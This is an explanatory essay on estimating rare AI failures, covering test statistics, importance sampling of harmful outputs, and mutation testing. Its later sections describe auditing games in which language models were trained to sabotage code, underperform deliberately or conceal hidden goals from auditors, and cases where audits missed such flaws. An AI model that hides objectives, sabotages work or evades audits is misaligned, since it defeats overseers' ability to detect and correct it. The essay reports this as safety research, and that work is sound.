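If an assistant fails in about one of every 10 million conversations and has 10 million a day, it would fail about once a day, but a test of a million conversations would probably show no failures.

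The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the prompt alone decides whether the model fails, running each of 1,000 prompts 1,000 times gives a limit of 0.3%, not the 0.0003% that a million separate prompts would give. The rule also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

A test run without failures also applies only to the model that was tested. If a tester finds one failure in n tests, the 95% limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n. The developer may then retrain the model to remove the failure, but retraining changes the weights that produce all its other responses. To claim the 3/n limit for zero failures, the tester has to run n new tests on the retrained model without a failure or argue that the old results still apply.

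### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem in software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machinery. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 342 years.

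In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also conclude that reliability growth models, which forecast future failures from those found and repaired so far, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

Their conclusion also applies to fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately programmed versions of the same program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each version separately would be feasible, but the tester would also have to show that they fail independently, and they may not, because programmers can misread the same ambiguous requirement in the same way. Showing by testing that joint failures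 happen less than once per billion hours takes as long as showing the same failure rate for a single program.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the required levels of dependability often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at its strictest safety level, while another part states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

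Statistical testing can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". For example, a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is often practical.

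The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A thousand cars that each drove 100 miles a day would need more than eight years, and their software would probably change several times in that time.

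Chat conversations are much easier to repeat than miles or flight hours. If it costs one cent to generate and grade a conversation, 30 million would cost $300,000, which a large developer could afford. If an agent's task takes several hours and costs $10, 30 million tasks would cost $300 million. The cost rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so a limit of one in a billion would cost 100 times as much in both cases.

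### The probability of something new

The rule of three concerns a single event, such as "the model fails". A tester may instead want to know the total probability of all the kinds of request that have not appeared in the sample, which is called the missing mass.

It is possible to estimate the missing mass without listing the unseen kinds. The Good–Turing estimator, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds that occurred exactly once by the sample size:

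missing mass ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / n

For example, if 12 topics each occurred once in a sample of 100 conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation has a new topic is 12%.

This works because of how each kind contributes to the two quantities. A kind with probability p is absent from all n conversations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass. It occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives its average contribution to the estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare kind. For a common kind, both contributions are close to zero in a large sample.

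*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites an earlier proof that the estimator is off by at most 1/n on average, though individual estimates vary more. The paper's results imply a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points in the worst case for a sample of 1,000. It also shows that no other estimator could reduce this worst-case error below about 1.6 points.

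Statisticians call 1 minus the missing mass the sample coverage. It is a real coverage percentage whose denominator is total probability, and a tester can estimate it without a complete list of items or the probability of any item. This makes it one of the best counterexamples to the claim that open-ended systems have no denominator.

The estimate suits fuzzing, which tests a program with automatically generated inputs. A tool can record the path that each input takes through the code and treat each path as a kind. If 50 paths occurred exactly once in a million random inputs, the next input has an estimated one in 20,000 chance of taking a new path. Any fault that lies only on undiscovered paths should therefore appear no more often than that.

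This estimate has limits even for ordinary software. It describes the fuzzer's inputs, which may look nothing like those of real users. Some fuzzers also create inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code, so the draws are not independent. But an ordinary program's code at least determines which inputs share a path, whereas for a language model the tester has to decide which prompts belong together.

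### Ten topics or a thousand texts

Suppose a tester samples 1,000 prompts, no two of them identical, and groups them in different ways:

| What counts as a kind | Kinds seen | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Topic and language | 60 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Topic, language and type of user | 400 | 220 | 22% |
| Exact text | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

The same prompts have a sample coverage of 100% in the first row and 0% in the last. Splitting kinds more finely can never lower the estimate, because a prompt that was the only one of its kind remains the only one.

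These estimates are compatible, since a new prompt will probably belong to a familiar topic and almost certainly have a new wording. Neither estimate shows whether the model will respond well, because it may fail on one of the ten familiar topics and may handle most new wordings well. To predict that, the tester would need kinds of prompt within which the model behaves uniformly, the same requirement that count denominators could not meet.

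The April preprint *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in real data. It defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of the states that occur fewer than τ times in a sample. One of its datasets contains 1,533 five-second recordings from two people wearing motion sensors. Pal and colleagues first treated each of 14 activities as a state. They then divided the activities by the tilt of the sensor, which gave 44 observed states, and by the intensity of movement, which gave 78. The estimated blind-spot mass rose with these refinements, although the recordings stayed the same.

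The abstract describes a Good–Turing estimate of blind-spot mass, but according to the methods section, all the results use "plug-in" probabilities. Each state's probability is its share of the sample, so a state that never occurred has a probability of zero. With τ = 1, blind-spot mass should equal the missing mass, but the plug-in method always gives 0%, however many states are missing.

With τ = 2, the plug-in method adds up the shares of the states that occurred once, which is the Good–Turing estimate for τ = 1. The same shift applies at higher thresholds, so the plug-in figure for τ = 5 is the Good–Turing figure for τ = 4. If the published results follow the methods section, they tend to understate the quantity that the paper defines. Both the definition and the Good–Turing estimate also assume independent samples, but consecutive recordings in the motion data overlap by half.

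Pal and colleagues report the same blind-spot mass, 94.9% at τ = 5, for a different set of motion recordings and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis. They take this as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems. The hospital figure means about 261 of the 275 patients shared a main diagnosis with at most three others, which is unsurprising in so small a sample with so many possible diagnoses. For the motion data, they used an even finer division than the one with 78 states. The two figures agree only because of that choice, so the agreement is weak evidence for a general rule.

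They also derive what they call a "coverage-imposed" ceiling on accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-represented states + B × accuracy in the others

Here B is the blind-spot mass. The equation is correct, but it limits accuracy only if the model does badly in poorly represented states. If B is 95% and the model is right 90% of the time in those states, overall accuracy is at least 85.5% and can reach 90.5%. For a language model, nearly every long prompt is a new text, so we can infer little about performance from a large blind-spot mass alone.

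The estimator can be more useful when the kinds it counts are types of failure. Suppose a tester examines 100,000 sampled conversations and finds 30 failures of eight types, three of which occurred once. If all the successful conversations count as one more kind, the estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new type of failure is three in 100,000. This gives the developer some idea of how much testing remains, though the estimate depends on how the tester separates one type of failure from another. If the tester had found no failures, the estimate would be zero, while the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to three in 100,000.

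### Extrapolation from the riskiest queries

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a passing model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows a particular unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities in a small test to the highest that a much larger number of queries would contain.

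Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. They assume the Gumbel shape, under which the highest scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

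Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that about one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Extending the line gives:

| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
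| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and then to about 10⁻²·⁷. A single response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown no failures, so the tester would have had nothing to extrapolate from.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without generating many responses.

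The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

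The method still did better than a simpler one, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk less often (34% of the time, compared with 72%). In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any response that contained a telltale keyword, instead of counting only one exact answer. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5.

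The total risk can be high even when each query's risk is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they study changes in the number of queries but not in their type, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would be six.

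Even if the distribution stays the same, the line can miss failures caused by queries unlike those in the test. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query. If it doesn't, the tester fits the line to the other queries and may forecast a highest elicitation probability of one in 60 for 100,000 queries. But there is a 63% chance that those 100,000 queries include the phrase, which would make the highest probability 1. Extrapolation works when the riskiest queries are more extreme versions of those in the test, but the tester can't confirm this from the test.

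### Rare responses to a known prompt

A tester can also hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the model gives a harmful response to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They compared a single response, made by always choosing the most probable token, with 10,000 randomly sampled responses:

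| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The fifth model, Llama-3.2-1B, went from 16.6% to 99.5%. These are small models, but the results show how much a test with one response per prompt can miss.

Some of the increase may come from grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Measuring a rare failure therefore requires either a grader whose false alarms are even rarer than the failure, or people to check the responses it flags.

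Sampling 10,000 responses per prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which uses the same principle as the correction for cold soups. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then give each harmful response a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and those 100 have an average weight of 1/2,000. The estimated rate for the original model is (100/500) × (1/2,000), or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial model.

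They also applied it to 25 rewordings of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%, although none of the rewordings was designed as an attack. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to another with the same meaning.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But they divided the rewordings at random, so almost every original request would have had versions in both groups. This is an easier test than predicting the response to a request on a new subject.

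In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to events as rare as one in a billion, again for a fixed prompt. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, and used two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For the rarest events in the experiments they could verify best, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of preparing the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

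This kind of estimate also has a coverage problem. Suppose a failure can happen in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million. If the altered model often fails in the first way and almost never in the second, most samples will contain only the first. The tester will then estimate a rate of one in a million, half the true rate, and the results will look stable. Yang and colleagues write that the weights a tester observes "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

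Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be the last of six steps, each of which happens in a tenth of the cases that reach the previous step. A tester can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample and multiply the results. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this approach to the internal activations of small language models, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The samples come from a statistical approximation of those activations, so the estimate also depends on how well the approximation fits.

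Parulekar and Liu found that methods that search directly for rare inputs often found none for the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Among the remaining methods, theirs often did best when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse, as they might be in an audit for catastrophic failures.

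*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, with no need for an altered one. The method periodically shifts sampling effort towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

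Importance sampling over responses greatly reduces the number of samples needed to measure the failure rate for one prompt. But to estimate the failure rate across users' prompts, a developer still has to weight each prompt by how often users send it. Angell and colleagues suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts as future work. For longer conversations, the developer would also need to simulate users' replies, and the estimate would then depend on how realistic those replies are.

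## Planted faults as a denominator

Testers don't know how many faults a system has, so they can't report what share of them they found. But they can plant some faults themselves and count how many the tests detect. They know every planted fault before testing starts, and each one is a failure.

### Mutation testing

The function below calculates how much change the vending machine owes. If the customer hasn't paid enough, the machine waits for more coins and owes nothing yet.

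```
1  if paid > price:
2      return paid - price
3  return 0
```

In mutation testing, a tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. Suppose a drink costs 150 cents. In test A the customer pays 200, and in test B exactly 150.

| Change | Test A (original returns 50) | Test B (original returns 0) | Mutant |
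|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1: ">" becomes "<" | 0 | 0 | Killed |
| Line 2: "−" becomes "+" | 350 | 0 | Killed |
| Line 3: "0" becomes "1" | 50 | 1 | Killed |
| Line 1: the condition is always true | 50 | 0 | Alive |
| Line 1: ">" becomes "≥" | 50 | 0 | Alive |

The two tests reach 100% statement and branch coverage, but neither kills the mutant whose condition is always true. Killing it requires a test in which the customer has paid too little. If the customer has paid 100 cents, for example, the original returns 0 and the mutant returns −50.

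No test can kill the last mutant, because subtracting 150 from 150 also gives 0. It is an equivalent mutant, and testers leave such mutants out of the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that are not equivalent

Here the score is 3/4, or 75%. This denominator is undecidable in general because finding it requires recognising every equivalent mutant. A change to a line that can never run has no effect, so a tool that recognised every equivalent mutant could also find every unreachable line, which no tool can do. In practice, a person can inspect the surviving mutants but may misjudge some of them.

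The tester also chooses which changes the tool makes. The tool could add four more mutants, in which line 2 returns the price, the payment, their product or their quotient. Test A kills all four, so the score rises to 7/8, or 88%, without any new tests. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, therefore calls a mutant useful only if few tests can tell it from the original.

### Two hypotheses about programmers' mistakes

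A high mutation score matters only if tests that kill mutants also find real faults. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a faulty program differs only slightly from a correct one. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that the programmer understands the task well, so a program that fails to do it is at least "close" to doing so.

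For mistakes larger than a mistyped symbol, mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, describe as the tendency of tests that uncover simple errors to uncover much more complex ones too. According to *Fault-Based Testing*, this is plausible because a complex fault amounts to several small changes, and a test that detects one of them will often detect the combination, unless the others hide its effect. For example, if a program adds 10 cents to both the payment and the price by mistake, the customer still gets the correct change.

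Mutation testing is guaranteed to find faults only if both hypotheses hold. The forgotten refund for customers who lose their change violates the first hypothesis, because no small edit to the existing code would produce the missing check.

A mutation score also depends on comparing mutants with the original program, which may itself be wrong. The textbook's own example, a program that converts line endings in text files, turned out to have a fault. A test that was expected to kill one of the mutants didn't, because the original failed in the same way. One coauthor had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

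### Mills's estimate of the remaining faults

Harlan Mills proposed using planted faults to estimate the number of native ones, meaning those that were already in the program. Suppose a tester plants 20 faults, and testing then finds 10 of them along with 15 native faults. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the tests have found half of each:

native faults ≈ 15 × 20/10 = 30

About 15 native faults would then remain. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for such estimates. The limits are wide with numbers this small, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 18 to 64 native faults.

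The interval doesn't account for the error from planting the wrong kind of fault. If native faults are half as easy to find as planted ones, the tests found only a quarter of them, and the total is 60. *Fault-Based Testing* compares this mistake to tagging one species of fish to count another. It adds that the estimate is unjustified if the tester designs tests to catch particular planted faults, which is like using special bait for the tagged fish. Even so, it says a prediction with known weaknesses is better than a guess.

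### Auditing games

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a language model by training it to misbehave. In an auditing game, they give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is and have to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They had trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its training scored responses, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. All four teams were looking for the same flaw, so this 75% success rate doesn't measure how many kinds of flaw a team would find. In another game from 2025, auditors who could only send prompts and read the responses failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

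In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent turned about 700 starting instructions into about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to judge the results, and he identified all five models correctly.

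The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had provoked clear sabotage from the other two, and this was almost always flagged correctly in the notes on individual conversations. But the evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations into averages and a summary. A coverage figure based on inputs would have counted these conversations in full, since the agent had run the right tests. Comparing its report with the planted flaws showed that it had left out the sabotage it provoked.

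### AuditBench

AuditBench has many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

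The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
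| Chat, plus records of an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Extra access sometimes did harm. The honesty tool often made models confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

The share found also depends on which flaws the benchmark contains. With ordinary chat, the agent found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Averaged over the tools, the success rate also varied with how the flaws were planted, from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. The same auditor would therefore score 44% on a benchmark with three easy models for every hard one, and 29% on a benchmark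 with the opposite mix.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the models, covering six of the 14 behaviours. This made it practical to improve the tools, but it is close to the special bait the textbook warns about. On the other hand, they acknowledge that better tools would probably find more flaws, so the results aren't an upper limit on what auditors can achieve.

### Assessment reliability

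A developer would most like to know the assessment reliability of its audits, which is the chance that pre-release tests would detect a misaligned model. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability m that its new model has a serious hidden flaw, and the audit detects such flaws with probability d. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a flaw after a clean audit is:

m(1 − d) / (m(1 − d) + 1 − m)

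With m = 10%, the result depends on d as follows:

| Chance of detection (d) | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

No measure of input coverage can replace d in this formula, because an audit that covers 95% of a list of topics could have almost any chance of detecting a hidden flaw.

Establishing a high value of d takes many planted flaws. An audit with a 37% chance of detecting each flaw still has a 5% chance of catching three out of three, so the success of Treutlein and colleagues with three saboteurs rules out only detection rates below about 37%, at 95% confidence. To support a rate of at least 95%, an audit would have to catch 59 planted flaws in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The flaws would also have to be independent. AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours, and thousands of repeated attempts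 would not increase that number.

The formula assumes no false alarms. AuditBench can't measure how often they occur because every model in it has a planted flaw, so an agent that always suspected something would not be penalized. Treutlein and colleagues' two harmless models provide a small check on false alarms. The human auditor estimated the probability of sabotage at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

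Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) counts four exercises in which Anthropic audited deliberately misaligned models, and says the audit missed the flaw in the latest one, which makes the detection rate 75%. The model in that exercise introduced bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. Among all the flawed models described in the text and footnotes, the audits caught 15 of 19, or 79%. They found one of the two flaws that Anthropic had deliberately made hard to find.

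Anthropic replies that its current internal use of the model never triggers the missed flaw, so the flaw would do no harm there, and that its monitoring system did detect the behaviour. This is reasonable for present use, but Anthropic adds that a new tool could change how people use the model and so trigger such a flaw.

### How natural flaws may differ

All of these calculations assume that an audit is as good at finding natural flaws as planted ones. The error could go in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted flaw easier to find than one that emerged gradually. But their models were also trained not to confess, and a model with a natural flaw may not have been. In the sabotage game, the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. But the saboteurs damaged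 some code unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

The two hypotheses behind mutation testing are weaker for language models. A program with a typing mistake is one edit away from a correct program, but nobody has a correct general-purpose model to compare with. Success at finding simple flaws also doesn't reliably carry over to harder ones. The automated agent caught the model that Treutlein and colleagues had trained for blatant sabotage but missed the two they had trained on subtler examples. In AuditBench, tools that helped with the easier models often made results worse on the harder ones.

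Researchers can make planted flaws more like natural ones by letting them emerge from realistic training. Anthropic describes four models that it deliberately misaligned using realistic variants of its normal training process. Its automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparable models that were not deliberately misaligned, and a brief human review found highly concerning deception in each. These models are better evidence about natural flaws than a model instructed to behave oddly, though Anthropic still chose which variants to train.

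People close to the audit usually choose the flaws. Several AuditBench researchers work at Anthropic, and the auditor in the sabotage game does the same job in the company's real audits, though he didn't know which models in the game were saboteurs. Having an outside group choose the flaws would remove the temptation to plant easy ones, but that group still couldn't plant a flaw that nobody had thought of.

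At least one serious natural problem has escaped these audits. After cybersecurity incidents involving Claude Mythos 5 and other models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A single miss doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural flaws existed. Mills's formula would also need a count of the natural flaws the audit found, which is difficult because behaviours have no line numbers to separate one from another. In AuditBench, for example, the agent misidentified a planted tendency to become ever more enthusiastic as flattery.

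A missed flaw is useful even if it isn't typical. Anthropic learned of a specific gap in its audit from the model with the memory file, and could try to close that gap by testing models over several sessions with a shared file. After that change, catching the same model would be weak evidence that the audit can find other flaws.
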